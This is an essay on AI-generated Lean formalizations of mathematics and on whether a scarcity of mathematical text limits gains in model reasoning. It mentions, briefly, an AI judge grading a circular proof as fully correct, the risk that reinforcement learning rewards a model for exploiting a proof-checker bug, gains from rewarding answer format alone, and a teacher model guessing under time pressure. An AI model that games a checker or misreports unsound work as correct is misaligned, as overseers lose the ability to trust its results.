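Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads another effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. The theorem is false if stated for Lean's natural numbers, because they include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

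Buzzard asked the same question about OpenAI's release of October 2026, which contained 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with Lean code. He counts 290 results with code, and for about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. Buzzard has no reason to think that the other results will fail such checks, but in many cases nobody has done them yet.

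The check is harder for some theorems than for others. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its version matches Mathlib's. The statement about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This makes sense, since a wrongly defined group in the list would probably make the classification false.

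Some errors get past that test. In the Kakeya project, one statement assumed that a shape formed from tubes was equal to a plank, which can never happen. An agent proved the statement easily, because anything follows from an impossible assumption. Human reviewers missed the mistake, but a newer model found it. Definitions are another weak point, because they contain no proof for Lean to check. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that left two conditions out of a rule of logic. Lean accepted the rule, even though it allowed invalid inferences.

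Asher and colleagues report that experts found similar faults in Atlas within hours of its release. Some theorems included their main content as an assumption, and an AI judge had given full marks to a circular argument. Rammal and colleagues had found that their automatic grades agreed with human experts' opinions, but only for one book.

The checker can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a very short false proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic had also run its own proof through two independent checkers, which makes this kind of error less likely.

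These faults matter less for some kinds of training than they do for mathematics. AlphaProof was able to learn from mistranslated statements because it only needed something to prove or disprove. But a model learning to translate textbooks would learn to repeat the mistakes. A bug in the checker could be even worse, because reinforcement learning would reward a model for exploiting it.

### Whether people will use the libraries

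Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. They expect formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem to bring little benefit, because mathematicians already believed the theorem and others will be able to do little with the code. They also cite the company Math, Inc.'s formalization of sphere-packing results. The mathematicians already working on the problem tried to clean up the machine-written code, but found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with help from AI. New results are different, and Avigad and colleagues accept that Lean helped settle whether OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was correct.

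Anthropic's announcement quotes Buzzard as saying that machine-written code is "now robust enough to be built upon". Claude's agents built thousands of theorems on top of one another, which shows that machine-written code can support more machine-written code. Mathematicians may still prefer definitions that are more general and easier to work with, and Anthropic acknowledges that its proof isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

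Axiom has the strongest reply to the charge of uselessness. In *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, it contrasts the finite groups proof, which serves a single theorem, with the Stacks library, whose definitions and lemmas it designed for reuse in other proofs. Axiom also separates code that a person has checked and brought up to Mathlib's standards from code that still needs this review. The review could be slow. If an engineer read 10,000 lines a day, the rate Asher and colleagues imagine, reading 16 million lines would take more than four years.

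### Whether the new code has improved any model

AlphaProof shows that training on machine-written proofs can work. During its main stage, 90% of the training examples came from proofs and disproofs it had found, and 10% from Mathlib. But those proofs and disproofs were for separate problems, mostly from competitions, while the new libraries consist of long chains of definitions and lemmas.

There seems to be no public evidence yet that training on any of the four libraries has improved a model. Rammal and colleagues don't report using Atlas for training. Meta's slides about Atlas mention the limited supply of checked proofs as one reason mathematics is hard for AI, but they list reuse, outside tests and quality control as the next steps. Anthropic's account of the Fermat project doesn't mention training on the proof, and Axiom presents the Stacks library as a library for researchers and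 AI agents to import.

Importing could help training indirectly, because a prover can practise only on problems that can be stated with the definitions in its library. Hubert and colleagues left Olympiad geometry to another system because Mathlib lacked what AlphaProof needed for it. A library that covers algebraic geometry would let developers set problems in that field, even if no model trained on the library's text.

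## Does a limited supply of mathematics hold back gains in reasoning?

A limited supply of human-written mathematics has not stopped AI models from getting better at it, and in 2026 they proved theorems whose proofs no training text could have contained. The limit may still have slowed them, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The argument that it must slow them has four steps:

1. Models reason better about mathematics when they train on more of it.
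2. People have written a finite amount, and developers have already collected most of what is usable.
3. Neither repetition nor synthetic data can replace new human writing.
4. Gains in reasoning must therefore slow as new text runs out.

Good evidence supports the first step. When Azerbayev and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter coding model on 50 billion more tokens, nearly all from Proof-Pile-2, its score on MATH rose from 12.2% to 25.0%. The second step is roughly right for the open web, where repeated searches now find few new pages, though private collections and books are harder to count. Most of the disagreement is about the third step.

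### Who has made the argument

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts when language models will use up public human text of every kind. The revised version estimates the effective stock at around 400 trillion tokens, after allowing for low-quality pages and some repetition. It predicts that the largest training runs will reach that size between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. An earlier version predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024 (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*), but models kept improving after that date.

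Nobody can check the revised forecast yet, partly because leading developers rarely disclose how much text they use. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had trained on up to 36 trillion tokens by 2025. That is less than a tenth of the estimated stock.

In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) called data scarcity "a major roadblock" to teaching models advanced mathematics from ordinary text. At the time, models succeeded mostly at high-school problems. One collection of formal proofs in six languages was only 500 megabytes. They expected research-level data to always be scarce, because a field with plenty of text may have little left to discover.

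Neither group accepted the fourth step. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to overcome the shortage, and considered synthetic data especially promising in mathematics because programs can check the answers. Yang and colleagues recommended formal proofs for a similar reason. Both expectations have been fairly accurate. The four Lean libraries that AI agents wrote in 2026 total roughly 3 gigabytes if their lines are as long as Mathlib's, which is six times the size of the collection that Yang and colleagues described.

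*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) comes closer to arguing that a limited supply of mathematics holds back gains in reasoning. It calls data "the true limiting factor" because the web grows roughly linearly while the computing power for training grows exponentially, and it lists mathematical text among the scarcest kinds of data.

### How far repetition stretches a corpus

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to test how much models learn from repeated text. In one comparison, they trained one model on 178 billion different tokens once, and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, was only 0.5% higher. Further repetition helped less and less, and added little after about 16 passes through the data.

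They summarized the results in a formula. If a model trains for E epochs on U different tokens, the training is worth about as much as one pass over D′ fresh tokens, where

$$D' = U\left[1 + 15\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/15}\right)\right]$$

However large E becomes, D′ never exceeds 16 times U.

The smaller Llemma model shows what this means for a real mathematical corpus. Azerbayev and colleagues trained it on 200 billion tokens, 95% of them from the 55-billion-token Proof-Pile-2:

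$$E = \frac{0.95 \times 200}{55} \approx 3.5$$

By the formula, training on those 190 billion tokens was about as useful as training on 179 billion fresh ones, a loss of around 6% from repetition. Web pages had extra weight in the mix, so the model saw them more often than average. If it saw code at the average rate, it saw the web pages about seven times. By the same formula, training on them was still 85% as useful as training on fresh text.

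Newer experiments are less encouraging about heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after a critical number of epochs, which they estimate as

$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

where D is the total number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. For the smaller Llemma model, with 7 billion parameters, this gives about six epochs. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model behind the formula had 361 million parameters and Llemma started from a model that had already been trained.

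Chai and Xiong also found that too much repetition can do harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The harm began after fewer passes in larger models. On a corpus of 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

This is probably the best evidence for the scarcity argument, since models keep growing while the stock of human mathematics grows slowly. It's unclear how well it applies to the leading models, which mix mathematics with trillions of tokens of other text. Both groups measured how well models predict general text, which isn't the same as how well they reason.

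According to *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Meta's Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning. Four passes over the 300 billion tokens of mathematics on the open web would supply 1.2 trillion, so much of Llama 3's total was probably synthetic, only loosely mathematical, or repeated more than four times.

### How few examples a pretrained model needs

Later stages of training can work with very little data. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that existing models solved easily, and chose 817 that covered varied topics. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these problems, each paired with a detailed solution. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. When they instead fine-tuned the original model on 100,000 less carefully chosen examples, its score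 fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small Qwen2.5-Math model on a single problem, which the model attempted about a thousand times at each training step. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

One of the most effective examples was a routine question about wind pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do everything except, in some attempts, the final cube root. The group then changed the answer that earned the reward:

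| Training on the sail problem | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8, the answer in the dataset | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer | 57.0% |
| Reward for 929725, an absurd answer | 64.4% |
| No reward, only encouragement to vary the output | 63.4% |

The model almost never gave the answer 929725, so rewarding that answer can't have taught it much mathematics. Much of the improvement seems to come from presenting answers in the expected format. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this for some of their examples and for the full set of problems, and *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) notes that a reward for format alone recovers most of the gain from one-example training.

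Some of the improvement may also come from memorized test problems. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave a larger Qwen2.5-Math model the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, but it completed none on a newer test. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced reliable gains.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, dispute that memorization is the main cause, because incorrect rewards also helped on some tasks that showed no sign of having leaked into the training data. They think such shortcuts work when the model is already good at the task. On unfamiliar logic puzzles, correct rewards raised a Qwen model's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, and random rewards raised it only to 10.2%. Under either explanation, the result depends on pretraining.

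Ye and colleagues' small dataset has limits. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy on harder AIME problems rose with the number of fine-tuning examples, but more and more slowly, and levelled off at about 65%. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) compared how well models recover from misleading reasoning inserted into their work, and Ye and colleagues' model did worst. In further tests, models trained on small datasets weren't always worse at this, but their results varied greatly between checkpoints.

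These gains still depend on pretraining data. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples, it scored only 10.0% on the AIME. The main difference was that the newer model had pretrained on better data, especially in mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues used the Qwen2.5-Math family, whose mathematical corpus Zhou and colleagues put at 1 trillion tokens. The 817 solutions also came partly from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose own training data isn't counted in the 817. A few examples can help a model use what it has already learned, but a shortage of pretraining text would still limit what it learns.

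### A small model trained mostly on mathematics

Limite 1B, released in November 2026, is a better test of whether synthetic text can make up for a shortage. It has about 1 billion parameters and started from scratch, so it inherited nothing from an earlier model's pretraining. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, describe a mixture of 346 billion tokens, of which they used 236 billion:

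- Problems with solutions, some by people and some by models, made up 46%.
- Synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and conversations made up 19%.
- Filtered web pages made up 35%, and about two fifths of that was synthetic rewriting.

At least a third of the mixture was therefore synthetic. If the tokens used had the same proportions as the mixture, only about 50 billion came from web pages in their original wording, plus an unknown number from human-written solutions.

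The finished model scored 94.0% on the 2026 AIME and 74.3% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems. The group had removed text that overlapped with its tests. It estimated that models with similar AIME scores used ten to a thousand times as much computing power in training.

These scores also depended on training after pretraining. The pretrained model solved 3.3% of the AIME problems, or 16.9% when prompted to reason first. The group then trained it to imitate a 3-billion-parameter model's predictions on 5.5 million solutions, about 26 billion tokens in all. Three rounds of reinforcement learning followed, with short stages of fine-tuning in between.

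For competition problems, Limite is strong evidence against the third step of the scarcity argument. A corpus smaller than MegaMath, much of it machine-written, was enough for an excellent score. But the models that wrote this text and supplied the solutions had themselves learned from human writing, so we can't tell from this experiment how much human mathematics the whole chain of models needed. Prignano and colleagues also warn that Limite may be weak at formal proofs and in its knowledge of the mathematical literature, both of which matter in research.

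### What the 2026 proofs rule out

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

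Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

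These proofs show that the limited stock of human-written mathematics does not restrict models to roughly what people have already proved. The models may have learned all their techniques from human text, but they combined or extended them to get results that nobody had written down. In late 2024, Yang and colleagues still considered it an open question whether training on ordinary text would take models beyond high-school competitions.

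The proofs don't establish what caused the gains. OpenAI hasn't published the training data of the models that found them, so the gains might come from private text, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, larger models or longer searches. The proofs also don't rule out an effect from the shortage, since models trained on ten times as much human mathematics might have reached the same results earlier or with less computation.

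### Narrower shortages

A shortage of particular kinds of data may limit gains in reasoning, even if the total amount of text isn't a tight limit. The clearest case is hard problems with answers that a program can check. In the first two rounds of Limite's reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem several times, and the training favoured attempts that did better than average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none is better than average, so a problem is most useful when the model solves it about half the time. The supply of such problems shrinks as the model improves.

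Prignano and colleagues responded by generating new problems. A model wrote a question, a program to solve it and a claimed answer, and the group kept the problem only if running the program again gave the same answer. Wrong answers became very rare. But each problem could take tens of thousands of tokens to generate, and the rewards had stopped rising by the end of the second round. The group believed reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model can already do, so they then fine-tuned the model on new material, including solutions by larger models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) takes a similar view and notes that a trained model's advantage often shrinks when the original model gets the same number of attempts.

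Proof assistants extend the method to problems that ask for a proof, but even AlphaProof's formal statements came from existing problems written in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues thought that in research mathematics, where few such problems exist, models would probably have to invent their own conjectures.

Records of failed attempts may also be scarce, because published proofs leave out the approaches that didn't work. Yang and colleagues point out that finished proofs contain many examples of promising steps, but examples of unpromising ones are much harder to find. Models can now produce both by searching for proofs themselves. Models also seem to learn more from solutions in which each step is clearly explained and checked. Ye and colleagues graded solutions to the same 500 problems on these qualities, and a model trained on the best ones scored about 15 points higher on the AIME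 than one trained on the worst.

Developers sometimes discard failed attempts. Prignano and colleagues threw out most solutions that missed the correct answer. They also removed those where the teacher model gave up and guessed, which they detected by phrases such as "given the time constraints". Correct solutions can still contain false starts, so some record of failure remains. But false starts on a competition problem may be a poor guide to how mathematicians choose a question, or decide after months that an approach won't work. Most of that reasoning probably never appears in a public document.

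The third shortage is in fields with little formal groundwork. Azerbayev and colleagues found that one large code collection held more than 700 gigabytes of Python but only 322 megabytes of Lean, a ratio of over 2,000 to 1. Some fields still lack even basic definitions in Lean. The libraries of 2026 show that agents can build those foundations when they have a textbook or a published proof to follow. A new field may have neither, and its specialists may not yet agree on the definitions.
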